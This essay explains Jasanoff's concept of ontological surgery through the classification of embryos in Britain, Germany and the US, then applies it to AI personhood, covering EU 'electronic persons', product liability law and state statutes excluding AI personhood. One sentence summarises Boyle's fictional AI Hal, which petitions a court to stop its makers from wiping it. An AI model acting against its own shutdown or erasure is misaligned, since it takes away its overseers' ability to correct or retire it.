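# Jasanoff's "ontological surgery" and decisions about AI personhood

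## What did Jasanoff mean by "ontological surgery"?

Ontological surgery is a term from science and technology studies for the official decisions that settle what a new and disputed entity is, and therefore how people may treat it. Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what kind of thing it is. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, technology and law at Harvard University, used the term in her chapter "Making the Facts of Life" in *Reframing Rights* (2011), a collection she edited. Her cases were human embryos, stem cells and human-animal chimeras (organisms with both human and animal cells). The term may also fit decisions about whether the law should treat AI systems as persons.

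The problem behind ontological surgery arises when a laboratory makes something that doesn't fit any existing legal category. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which led to its first birth in 1978, leaves human embryos outside the body, in a dish or a freezer. In *Borderlands of Life* (2020), Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler set out some possibilities for what such an embryo is. It might be inanimate matter, like tissue left over from an operation, or private property, or a human life with a citizen's claim to constitutional protection. A hospital can throw away surgical waste, owners can dispute property, and a state has to protect its citizens, so nobody can say what a technician may do with the embryo until someone has said what it is.

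### The ideas behind the term

Jasanoff, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, trained as a lawyer and then helped to build science and technology studies, a field that examines how researchers make knowledge and how societies take it up. Her account of surgery rests on her earlier idea of co-production. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, defined this as the proposition that the ways people know and represent the world "are inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". One of her examples is the African elephant, which went from "endangered" to "manageable" as African states negotiated a common position that people could both hunt and protect it, not because biologists had made a decisive finding.

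In co-production, science neither simply mirrors nature nor simply serves whoever holds power. Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting cases, and says that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". Ontological surgery should also be treated as a way of interpreting cases. No failed prediction could refute it, so its worth depends on whether it helps us notice something in real decisions that a plainer description would leave out.

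Bioconstitutionalism is Jasanoff's larger thesis that changes in the life sciences and in law together remake basic relations between people and the state. "Constitution" here includes the practices through which people and the institutions that regulate them work out how they stand in relation to each other, as well as any founding document. In an example from David Winickoff's chapter in the same book, American courts ruling on large forensic DNA databases treated convicted felons as a class of people with a lower expectation of privacy, according to the legal scholar Atina Krajewska's review, *S. Jasanoff (ed.): Reframing Rights* (2013). Jasanoff adds on her website that the law builds tacit assumptions, about ownership or gender for instance, into its answers to biological controversies, possibly without anyone noticing.

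Ontological politics is the wider contest over which kinds of things people take to exist and what they take those things to be. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which wants courts to recognise some animals as legal persons, takes part in this contest whether or not any court agrees. Ontological surgery also requires an institution that can make its answer binding.

### From ordering to surgery

Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005), published six years before the book, called much the same work "ontological ordering". She used the term for the task of classifying the things biotechnology produces that cross settled boundaries, and of resolving the moral dilemmas that come with their uncertain legal status.

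Jasanoff opened with the case of Diane Blood, a British widow who wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her husband, at her request and without his consent, as he lay dying of meningitis. British authorities refused. On appeal, the courts held that the lack of consent barred insemination only in Britain, and Blood later had two children after treatment in Brussels. Jasanoff compared two headlines from the day the news broke. The *Daily Telegraph* reported that a widow had won a fight to bear her dead husband's child, while the *Herald Tribune* reported that she had won the right to use her "spouse's sperm". Jasanoff reads the first as describing a family line and the second as describing a commodity, though the facts were identical. Courts, fertility clinics and newspapers all took part in this ordering.

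As Krajewska summarises the 2011 chapter, Jasanoff studied bioethics committees and councils in Britain, Germany and the United States. She found that each country's ideas about ethics, reason and expertise shaped the design of these bodies and led to different definitions of the new entities. Scientists then absorbed and perpetuated these classifications. Krajewska reports that Jasanoff calls this "process of making normative decisions" ontological surgery and treats it as one part of ontological politics. The decisions are normative because a sentence such as "this is not yet an embryo", though phrased as a description, works as a rule about what people may do when a regulator uses it.

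Laid out as a sequence, the operation runs like this:

1. A laboratory or clinic produces an entity that fits no existing category.
2. A body with authority, such as an ethics council, a legislature or a court, chooses a description of it.
3. The description places the entity in a legal category.
4. Duties and permissions follow from the category.
5. Scientists adopt the category and carry it on in their own work.

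The unclassified entity and the need for an institution to classify it both come from Jasanoff's 2005 article, which also links classification to permission. British law, she writes, draws a line at about fourteen days of development, and stem cells from before the line are "therefore lawfully available for research". The uptake by scientists comes from the 2011 chapter, according to Krajewska's account of it. The numbered order and the separation between choosing a description and assigning a legal category are reconstructions.

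In practice, the steps are less neatly ordered. People who choose a description usually know which permissions depend on it, and they may choose it for that reason. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court had to settle a dispute between rival parents over gestational surrogacy, in which a woman carries an embryo made from other people's egg and sperm. State family law had defined the woman who gives birth as the child's "natural mother". The court reinterpreted that provision and gave priority to the genetic parents, who had intended to have the child. Jasanoff discusses the case as an instance of ordering and does not call it surgery, but the court did what the numbered steps describe, and it needed to reach an outcome from the start.

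### A British case: the human admixed embryo

British regulation of human-animal mixtures shows ontological surgery in more detail. Hinterberger's *Regulating Estrangement* (2016) draws on fieldwork among regulators, scientists and ethicists between 2011 and 2014. She cites page 61 of Jasanoff's chapter for ontological surgery and sees new forms of it "in the spaces between law and biology". She calls the labour of keeping humans and other animals apart in law "regulatory estrangement", so the match with the steps above is an application of Jasanoff's concept and not Hinterberger's finding.

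After public and parliamentary debate between 2006 and 2008, Parliament added a new category, the "human admixed embryo", to the revised Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. It includes embryos with equal human and animal parts and embryos that are predominantly human. An embryo's category determines who regulates it, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has jurisdiction over human embryos and the Home Office, the interior ministry, over animal ones.

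In 2011 officials from both regulators met the Department of Health and the Academy of Medical Sciences in a north London office to work out what "predominantly" meant. Chimeric embryos worried them most, because the balance of human and animal cells can shift as the embryo grows, so an embryo might begin under one regulator and move towards the other's remit. Researchers had to stop growing a human embryo at fourteen days, while an animal embryo was unregulated until the middle of gestation and they could in principle keep it indefinitely. The group considered asking scientists to hold licences from both regulators from the start, in case the embryo became more human or more animal. That seemed cumbersome, and it conflicted with a legal system that required every entity to be either human or animal. Instead, the two regulators began to develop shared measures. In the meantime, an embryo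 containing animal DNA could still be legally human.

Biology did not determine this. The chair of an Academy of Medical Sciences report on animals containing human material told Hinterberger that, as gene sequencing and mixing experiments spread, "we all got used to the idea that life is a continuum". The statutes are little help either, since the embryo legislation does not define "human" and the law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates "other than man" without defining "man".

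The case is weaker evidence for the claim, in Krajewska's summary, that scientists internalise the official classifications. The chair's remark suggests that a researcher can fill in the correct licence application, human or animal, and still believe that the boundary is a convenience. Hinterberger's material has plenty of evidence that scientists comply with the classifications, but much less that they believe in them.

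### What the surgical image adds

Most of what Jasanoff means by "ontological surgery" could be called "classification", but the surgical metaphor implies that the cut is deliberate. If life is a continuum at the level of cells, someone has to choose where to divide it, and could have chosen another place. The metaphor also suggests that whoever makes the cut has the authority to do so, as a surgeon may do things to a body that would be assault from anyone else. Parliament can move an embryo from one regulator to another through its choice of a single adverb, whereas a columnist who calls an embryo a person does not change how it is regulated.

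The licence need not come from a statute, as it does in Britain. In the United States, stem cell oversight committees get their authority from scientific standing and the habit of compliance. Research institutions set up these committees under guidelines that the National Academy of Sciences issued in 2005. The guidelines are not law, but government bodies and universities treat them as binding. Committees ask researchers to account for the "human contributions" to any chimera they plan to make. When Hinterberger asked a former member of the group behind the guidelines what counts as a human contribution, the former member replied, "No, it's totally intuitive. I mean, what's the metric?" In a passage from her chapter that Hinterberger quotes, Jasanoff finds the committees revealing because they operate in a private sphere but are still "concerned with the legitimacy and enforceability" of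 what they decide.

The surgery metaphor is misleading in other respects. Surgeons normally operate for the patient's good and with the patient's consent, but an embryo cannot consent, and its classification mostly benefits researchers, future patients and officials who need a clear rule. Surgery also ends, whereas Hinterberger describes a disentangling of human from animal that has to continue for as long as laboratories produce new mixtures of the two.

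Charis Thompson's term "ontological choreography" suits that continuing work better. Thompson, who also wrote the elephant study in *States of Knowledge*, used it in *Making Parents* (2005), her book on fertility clinics, to describe how patients, staff, embryos, equipment, law and money have to be coordinated before a clinic can produce parents and children. Choreography has many participants and no single moment of decision, so "surgery", which implies an operator and a date, is the more useful term for asking who decided and by what right. Thompson, who came to know the American committees from the inside at Berkeley, judged that putting the rules into action was "first and foremost about enabling research", which shows that ontological surgery can have a purpose that the official description of the entity leaves out.

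### Krajewska's objection

Krajewska thought the biggest weakness of *Reframing Rights* was its failure to say what a constitution is. She argued that readers therefore cannot tell why the events in the book "reach the constitutional threshold" when other legal changes do not. She suspected that Jasanoff had the US Constitution and the Supreme Court in mind, but admitted that this was speculation. The collection seemed to her to be more about co-production than about bioconstitutionalism.

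This is a good objection to the large thesis, because if any regulation that matters counts as constitutional, calling it constitutional adds nothing. The objection is much weaker against ontological surgery. Without the word "constitutional", the story of the admixed embryo still has everything of interest: a new entity, an authorised description, two regulators and two very different sets of permissions.

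Krajewska made a related complaint that does apply to the narrower concept. She warned that the contributors blur the line between law and such things as soft-law instruments and the results of deliberation. Ethics councils often only advise, and if every opinion they issue counts as ontological surgery, then so does any influential essay. The concept therefore needs a test. A workable one, though not Jasanoff's own, is whether the description changed what somebody was able to do. The American stem cell committees pass this test because institutions treat the guidelines behind them as binding, while a council report that the legislature shelves fails it.

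Krajewska also regretted that the book ignored rival theories, including Niklas Luhmann's account of law as a self-organising system. On that account, "deliberate" would be too strong a word for the cut. The London meeting lends this some support. The officials there did choose, but from a short list that older statutes had fixed, and they found the double licence hard to reconcile with a law that recognised only two kinds of creature.

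Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha later restated the theory in *Constitutionalism at the Nexus of Life and Law* (2020). They present bioconstitutionalism as a concept that draws attention to "especially consequential forms of coproduction" where law meets life. This partly concedes Krajewska's impression of the book and makes the constitutional threshold a matter of degree. They also tie the idea to a political community's shared view of which kinds of reasoning, judgment and rule are proper in a well-ordered state. That is closer to a definition, though a lawyer trying to separate constitutional change from ordinary regulation would probably want more.

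Hurlbut and colleagues argue that scientific knowledge alone does not settle what life is for the purposes of government. If it did, a committee could take the answer from embryology and would not need ontological surgery. They say each society first interprets that knowledge through its own understanding of what life means and how to help it flourish, which would explain why countries with the same embryology have drawn the line in different places.

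## Why did three countries classify the same embryo differently?

The best evidence that countries interpret embryology for themselves comes from comparisons of Britain, Germany and the United States. Jasanoff compared how the three handled abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops in a 2005 article, and compared their bioethics bodies in a 2011 chapter. *Borderlands of Life*, which lists "ontological surgery" among its keywords, traced how the law treated IVF embryos over twenty-five years.

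Jasanoff and Metzler call their method comparative problematization. They compare what each country took the problem to be, rather than how each answered a shared question. This includes what sort of thing the embryo was, whether the state had a role in protecting it, and which office should supervise. In *Borderlands of Life*, they conclude that the three states understood their responsibilities towards human life in systematically different ways.

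The table shows each country's position in 2005 and is based mostly on Jasanoff's article. "Monsters" is her word for entities that threaten disorder by crossing settled boundaries of nature or society.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the line fell | About fourteen days, at the primitive streak | Fusion of the egg and sperm nuclei | No general line, only a 2001 cut-off date for federally funded cell lines |
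| What researchers could do | Use younger embryos under licence | Import older stem cell lines, but not create or destroy embryos | Use embryos with private money, where state law allowed |
| Who decided | Parliament and an expert authority | The Constitutional Court and parliament | Presidents, state courts, clinics and patients |
| Monsters | Permitted | Forbidden | Encouraged |

### How Britain arrived at fourteen days

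In 1982 the British government appointed Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to chair a committee on human fertilisation and embryology. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin 2019) reconstructs the committee's work from interviews and from files released in 2016. The crucial meeting, on 9 November 1983, opened with a count of the letters the committee had received. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Warnock had told her civil servants in confidence that she had no objection to such experiments at any stage. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, thought Warnock also accepted that public feeling required a cut-off point.

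The sixteen members had already agreed to ask how much protection an embryo should have, rather than when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. For practical purposes, they used the word "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. The briefing papers for November narrowed that definition. According to the papers, most cells of the early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, while "the embryo proper" grows from a small group of cells in the embryonic disc. An attached diagram showed twelve stages of development, with enlarged views of the disc for the last few. Franklin thinks the argument probably came from Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, whose own discussion paper has never been found.

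Franklin dates the choice of the primitive streak to this meeting, though her own evidence shows it was more gradual. The members arrived at a line of reasoning in November and settled on a number of days in December. The options had included five or six days, when implantation begins, and eleven or twelve, when it ends. A Home Office inspector had suggested twenty. Some members proposed fourteen because they believed scientists widely considered it reasonable. At about that age the primitive streak, a thickened line of cells, begins to form at one end of the disc.

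*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) describes the committee's moral reasons for stopping there. One was the possibility of pain. Neural development begins at around seventeen days, and the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. Another was individuality. An embryo can still split into twins until about the time the streak appears, so before then there is no single identifiable being to worry about. Warnock gave a further, administrative reason when Franklin and a colleague interviewed her in 2008. Anyone can count days, whereas a scientist could have disputed a developmental landmark alone by proposing a better one or arguing that a particular embryo was developing late.

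Parliament wrote both the primitive streak and a fourteen-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Under section 3, no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The next subsection adds that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of fourteen days from the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting any time in storage. A researcher who found no streak on day fifteen would still have to stop, because the law treats it as having appeared.

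Chan argues that Parliament's 14-day limit on embryo research reflected no firm position on the embryo's moral status, and was a compromise between groups who disagreed about whether the research was legitimate. Croft's recollection that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special" supports this. Seven of the Warnock committee's sixteen members dissented on some aspect of embryo research, but the rule still became law.

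In 2005, Jasanoff wrote that British law "for all practical purposes" did not regard younger embryos as biologically continuous with developed human life. But Warnock told Franklin that the committee had avoided saying anything of the kind. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Book Review*, Jasanoff describes the rule in her later book *Can Science Make Sense of Life?* as a compromise on a moral and legislative question, which fits the archive better. The concept of ontological surgery therefore needs a qualification, because officials can fix how people treat a thing without settling what it is. In Britain, this probably made agreement possible. Some members of Parliament thought the embryo sacred and others thought it a cluster of cells, so a declaration of its nature would have lost the support of one side.

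The arrangement lasted. In a passage that Franklin quotes, Jasanoff and Metzler list what the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority later approved, including stem cells from surplus IVF embryos, embryo testing to find a tissue match for a sick sibling, and mitochondrial donation. None of these approvals caused the uproar or deadlock that comparable proposals met in Germany and the United States.

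### Germany and the United States

According to Jasanoff, Germany's Constitutional Court held that under the Basic Law, the country's constitution, an embryo has full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. That moment was itself a choice, because fertilisation takes hours and the sperm is inside the egg well before the nuclei merge. In 1990 parliament required doctors to implant every IVF embryo in the woman who supplied the eggs, and allowed them to create no more than three. If doctors obey, no embryos are left over, so Germany avoided much of the work of classifying them. Jasanoff describes the law as, in effect, "an ontological prohibition", because it stops troublesome entities from coming into existence.

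The declaration did not dictate everything that followed, however. Germany kept abortion a crime but made exceptions to protect the woman's health, provided she had counselling. In 2002 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, let scientists import embryonic stem cells created before a fixed date. The cutoff was meant to ensure that nobody had destroyed an embryo for the sake of German research. German scientists could therefore work with cells from embryos that they could not lawfully have destroyed themselves. Jasanoff describes the morally relevant line here as one between ethics inside the nation and ethics outside it.

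In the United States no institution classified the embryo for the whole country. The Supreme Court based its abortion decisions in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) on a woman's constitutional liberty and did not decide what an embryo is. Private fertility clinics decided which tests to offer, and many advertised sex selection. The federal government exerted influence mainly through funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. When the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 in May 2005 to extend funding to stem cells from spare IVF embryos, he threatened a veto, objecting to "science which destroys life in order to save life".

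Jasanoff treats that phrase as ontological ordering because it puts a days-old embryo on a par with an adult patient. This ontological surgery changed what researchers could do only if they wanted federal money. A privately funded laboratory could use the same embryo.

Hinterberger's study of chimeras found a similar contrast. Both American and British regulators had to classify each entity as human or animal. Parliament had put a new category into statute, but American institutions divided the work among separate committees for human subjects, animals and embryonic material, and each university designed its own forms. Rochester asked researchers how the human cells might affect the animal's "species-specific behavior", while Harvard asked how the cells would integrate into the animal's tissues. In September 2015 the National Institutes of Health stopped funding research that put human stem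 cells into very early animal embryos. Scientists could continue with private money, and a year later the agency announced a special review in place of the ban. The study supports Jasanoff's comparison but is not fully independent, because Hinterberger worked within Jasanoff's framework and thanks her for advice.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only three countries, although other chapters in *Reframing Rights* discuss Italy, and it explains outcomes that Jasanoff already knew. Her account of the United States shows the risk in explaining known outcomes. She says Americans tend to let the market regulate innovation, which Bush's policy seems to contradict. She answers that Bush was selling "life" to voters as a political commodity, so the laws of the market applied there too. This answer is too easy, because if both permission and restriction count as the market at work, nothing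 an American president did could have been evidence against her theory.

Jasanoff's material on genetically modified crops is a better check on her explanation. Britain was permissive about embryos but turned against these crops after 1996, when it emerged that government advisers had concealed their uncertainty about mad cow disease. Jasanoff sees the same preference for cautious, case-by-case expert review in both policies. A stricter test would apply her explanation to an entity that none of these institutions had in mind when they made their rules.

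### Embryo models reopen the question

When the Warnock committee chose fourteen days as the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for more than a few days. Chan notes that in 2016 two research groups reached day thirteen or fourteen and stopped because of the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, observes that laboratories now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, not because the embryos would fail. It also observes that calls to review the rule have increased.

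A later deadline would not help with embryo models, which researchers grow from stem cells without any egg or sperm. In 2014 a team led by Aryeh Warmflash confined human stem cells to small patterned colonies, treated them with a signalling protein, and produced a primitive streak that was circular rather than straight, as it is in an embryo. Three years later Aach, Lunshof and colleagues, in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features*, named such structures SHEEFs and explained why the fourteen-day rule might miss them. The rule assumes that development follows a single path. In a normal embryo the streak forms before the nervous system, so stopping at the streak prevents any possibility of pain. But engineers who printed the right cells in the right arrangement might get neural tissue without a streak ever forming, and the rule would then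 not stop them.

The same laboratory had come close to this problem in 2011, when it injected human stem cells into mouse embryos from which it had removed the mouse cells, hoping to grow many tissues at once. The researchers began to worry about what they might produce and consulted their oversight committee, which found they had broken no existing guideline. Aach and colleagues therefore want limits tied directly to features that matter morally, such as the neural structures needed to feel pain.

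Chan thinks this is misdirected. If pain were the real concern, the rules for animal research would be enough, and hardly anyone believes they are enough for human embryos. People disagree about the embryo because they disagree about which properties give a being moral value, so a list of properties would restart the old argument. Chan seems right about the politics. But Aach and colleagues have found a gap in the rule, and appealing to the embryo's social position can't close it.

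The scientists first tried the name "SHELEs", pronounced like Jasanoff's first name, and changed it after public ridicule. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Jasanoff saw in the episode scientists' zeal to control new forms of life through "the Adamic power to name". She has a point that scientists get to name these forms first, but coining a word didn't permit anyone to do anything new, so it was a first step in ontological politics and not yet ontological surgery.

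Regulators have since had to decide, and their decisions vary a good deal. Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *What counts as an embryo?*, surveyed six Asian jurisdictions:

- South Korea and Taiwan define an embryo by fertilisation, so embryo models fall outside the definition.
- Japan defines it by the capacity to develop into an individual in the womb. An expert panel decided that present models differ enough from embryos not to qualify. Since April 2026 researchers have needed ethics review and must notify the ministry, but they face no fixed maximum culture period.
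- Singapore's definition covers embryos of fewer than fourteen days, counted from fertilisation or from other ways of starting development. No court has ruled on whether the last phrase includes models.
- China and Malaysia have no statutory definition. China issued guidelines on models in 2025, while Malaysia's guidelines don't mention them.

Britain limits embryo research to fourteen days, and in Singapore the same fourteen days have become part of the definition of "embryo". In the United States, no law determines when an embryo replica stops being a replica, according to McKay's *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect from the account of American habits that Jasanoff gave two decades earlier.

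### American embryos after 2022

In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which gave states far more freedom to protect embryos and fetuses. Weinstock (2026), in *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns*, found patients and clinics confused and worried about the consequences.

Alabama is the clearest case. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court held in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that frozen embryos were children under an 1872 statute on the wrongful death of a minor, wherever they were located. Three couples had sued after a hospital patient wandered into a storage room and dropped their embryos. Several clinics suspended IVF within days of the ruling. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the legislature gave IVF providers and patients immunity from liability for damage to embryos but left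 the court's definition in place. A frozen embryo could still be a child under Alabama law, but its parents had almost no claim against a clinic for its loss.

In December 2025 Puerto Rico's governor signed an amendment to the civil code that made the conceived child a natural person at any stage "within the mother's womb", according to the National Catholic Register's *Puerto Rico’s Penal Code Recognizes Unborn Babies as Human Beings*. JURIST's *Puerto Rico recognizes fetus as a human being under criminal law* (2026) explains that, after a February 2026 change to the penal code, killing a pregnant woman and thereby the conceived child counts as first-degree murder. Legislators held no public hearings, and the head of the island's medical association warned that doctors would turn away high-risk pregnancies to protect themselves. Abortion remains legal in Puerto Rico under certain conditions.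 Texas also recognises an "unborn child" as a victim of crime but bans nearly all abortions, so two places with much the same classification have opposite rules on abortion. Puerto Rico's reference to the womb also seems to exclude frozen embryos, which the Alabama court had included.

Elsewhere the classification depends on who brings a case. An Arizona man sued the clinic that prescribed the pills his then wife used for an abortion in 2018, and a court awarded him $67,500 on behalf of the embryo (Reason, *Arizona man awarded $67,500 on behalf of aborted embryo*, 2026). An anti-abortion group has sued seven Utah fertility clinics for wrongful death over discarded embryos (The Highland County Press, *Lawsuits challenging embryo disposal could hinder IVF*). In a June 2026 funding notice, the federal government called IVF embryos "children who already exist and are in need of a family". Yet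 people usually transfer embryos by contract as personal property, because states do not count them as children under adoption law (Cromer, *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates, is moving closer*, 2026).

Laboratory staff have no single answer either. *Enacting embryos*, an ethnography based on fifteen months of observation in American infertility medicine after *Dobbs*, describes professionals handling embryos as many kinds of entity, of which the unborn child is only one.

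### Could religion or party politics explain it?

A simpler explanation for these differences may be that embryos get protection where religious voters are influential and conservatives govern, and that "political culture" is an elaborate name for this pattern.

Party politics is a poor general explanation for the differences. Britain passed its permissive Act under Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, even though many of the government's supporters wanted a return to Victorian values and campaigners had hoped to use IVF regulation to overturn the 1967 Abortion Act. In the United States, a House with a Republican majority defied Bush on stem cells, and Ronald Reagan's widow and the conservative senator Orrin Hatch wanted looser rules. In Alabama, Republican judges declared frozen embryos to be children, and Republican legislators then shielded IVF clinics from liability.

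Religion explains more, but not in a simple way. In *Seize Back the Political Discourse on Life*, Jasanoff (2022) cites socially conservative, mostly Catholic countries that have liberalised abortion, including Ireland, Argentina and Italy. These examples concern pregnancy, and the law can treat embryos in a dish differently. According to Krajewska's summary of Metzler's chapter in *Reframing Rights*, embryos became legal persons in Italy because too few citizens voted in a referendum, after a contest in which the Catholic Church was closely involved.

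The Asian survey is a better test because it holds one tradition roughly constant. Sawai and colleagues find Confucian gradualism, the view that moral worth grows as a human life develops, in China, Japan and Taiwan. Yet the three define the embryo differently, or not at all. Malaysia consulted several faiths before adopting the fourteen-day limit, which is stricter than the classical Islamic view would require, since that view places ensoulment later in pregnancy.

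Religion still matters in the United States. Cromer traces the phrase "children who already exist" to a movement rooted in conservative Christian belief, and Jasanoff attributed Bush's stem cell policy to his need to keep a religious coalition together. But believers need an institution that can enforce their view. British opponents of embryo research had to win a majority in Parliament and failed. In Alabama, the plaintiffs had to persuade only the judges of one state court, and the legislature undid most of the ruling's practical effect in less than three weeks.

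## Which decisions about AI personhood fit the description?

Jasanoff has spoken publicly about AI, but she does not appear to have called any decision about it ontological surgery. On a Harvard Gazette podcast (2024), she asked where the technology helps or hurts people who want "a good society". In UChicago News' *How do we define human rights in the age of A.I.?*, she argued that AI already has built-in biases that favour some ways of life over others. Both remarks are about what AI does to people. In the UChicago News article, the philosopher David Gunkel is the one who asks whether AI is a thing or a person. Anyone who applies Jasanoff's term to AI is therefore extending it and has to show that it fits.

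### Who has made the connection

Deibel and Deibel (2025), in *Forgotten Boundaries in Law*, come closest. Citing *Reframing Rights*, they argue that stories about AI and brain technology reshape the legal order. On their account, "person" and "thing" are categories that "require constant management, surveillance and intervention". Their evidence is mostly Roman. Roman law treated slaves mainly as things, and made personhood depend on the capacity to own property, not on sentience or thought. But masters needed their slaves to trade, so the law recognised the *peculium*, a fund that allowed a slave to take on contractual responsibility. A separate legal action covered harm that slaves caused. Roman lawyers could therefore deal with what slaves did without making them legal persons.

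That history helps us think about AI liability, but Deibel and Deibel treat European AI law mainly as a set of narratives. They do not follow one act of classification from its proposal to its consequences.

James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, came to the subject through constitutional law. His *Endowed by Their Creator?* (2011), published the same year as *Reframing Rights*, treats two entities he invented as a single problem. Hal is an AI that passes for human in conversation and then petitions a court to stop its makers from wiping it. Vanna is a sex doll engineered from human and roundworm DNA, which looks like a woman but has no brainstem. Boyle thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that constitutional law would have to classify artificial entities with some but not all human attributes.

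Vanna's patent application works much as Jasanoff describes. In 1987 the US Patent and Trademark Office really did announce that it would not allow patents on human beings, and it suggested that applicants add the limitation "non-human" to any claim that might cover one. Vanna's fictional lawyers add it so that the patent will be allowed.

Boyle returned to the problem in *The Line* (2024). The extract from its AI chapter in *Artificial Intelligence* (Boyle, 2025) opens with a Victorian warning that machines may become conscious later even if they have little consciousness now. In *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, Rainie (2025) reports a keynote in which Boyle recalled that humans had denied personhood to other humans because of their sex or race. Boyle worries that whoever draws the line will draw it wrongly, while Jasanoff is more concerned with who draws it and by what authority.

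### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a new legal status for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". These robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*). The Parliament mainly wanted to ensure compensation for accidents. If nobody could trace an accident to a careless designer or owner, the robot itself would owe the money.

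Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots. They also argued that no existing form of personhood suited a robot. Corporate personhood, for instance, relies on people who direct the company and speak for it.

The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament reversed itself. Its resolution on civil liability for AI stated that AI systems have no legal personality and do not need it, because damage nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

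The 2017 resolution has the first parts of ontological surgery: a puzzling entity, an official body and a new description. But the Parliament could only make a request, and no robot, owner or victim gained a right or a duty from it. The resolution therefore fails the test of whether a description changed what somebody could do. The 2020 reversal fails it too, so both belong to ontological politics. So does Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, since the government has never released a document to substantiate it, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

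The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 attracted less attention, but it made a practical difference by classifying software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, which meets much of the need behind the 2017 proposal.

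Calling AI a "product" is a decision. American law has yet to settle whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). European legislators also had a choice, and they could make it without taking a view on whether machines think or feel. Their decision is the best European example of ontological surgery on AI, although nobody involved needed to mention personhood.

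### Exclusion statutes in American states

Exclusion statutes deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. The first, in Idaho, was mostly about things other than AI. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a member of the Idaho House of Representatives, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". According to Liebman, she seems to have realised within days that humans are animals and that corporations are arguably inanimate objects. The final law refers to "nonhuman animals". It also exempts corporations and other legal entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022, as Kalantry (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

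Utah followed with a chapter of its code, *Legal Personhood* (2024). Governmental entities, which include courts and the Legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on a list that begins with AI and also includes bodies of water, land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The chapter defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* and defines a body of water to include both still and moving water, but it does not define artificial intelligence.

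Utah's state legislature ruled out legal personhood for AI in general but left open which other category AI belongs in. The British Parliament, by contrast, gave the human admixed embryo both a name and a regulator when it created that legal category.

The statutes also have little practical effect. AI systems had no legal rights to lose, so the main effect, as AI Frontiers concedes, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. No American court had recognised it, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court refused even to treat an AI system as the author of a work under copyright law. The statutes therefore remove a power that judges had shown little sign of wanting to use. I would still count them, though only barely, as ontological surgery, because they change what judges can do.

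The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) says that every such law closes the question permanently. This is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, though repeal may be politically difficult.

Counts of these laws differ. AI Frontiers lists four, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and bills in twelve states since 2022. Liebman, whose article appeared in the month Tennessee's law was added to the statute book, counts only Idaho and Utah. North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and instead enacted a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Tennessee also used a definition, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) summarises as excluding AI, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state code. Such definitions govern how judges read the word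 in statutes, while Utah's prohibition also covers personhood that a court might develop through case law.

Four still appears to be the total in early December 2026. Several other states have considered bills:

- Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. The sponsor has said he will look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).
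- Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. It was still in a House committee in April.
- In Kentucky, a Democratic representative announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

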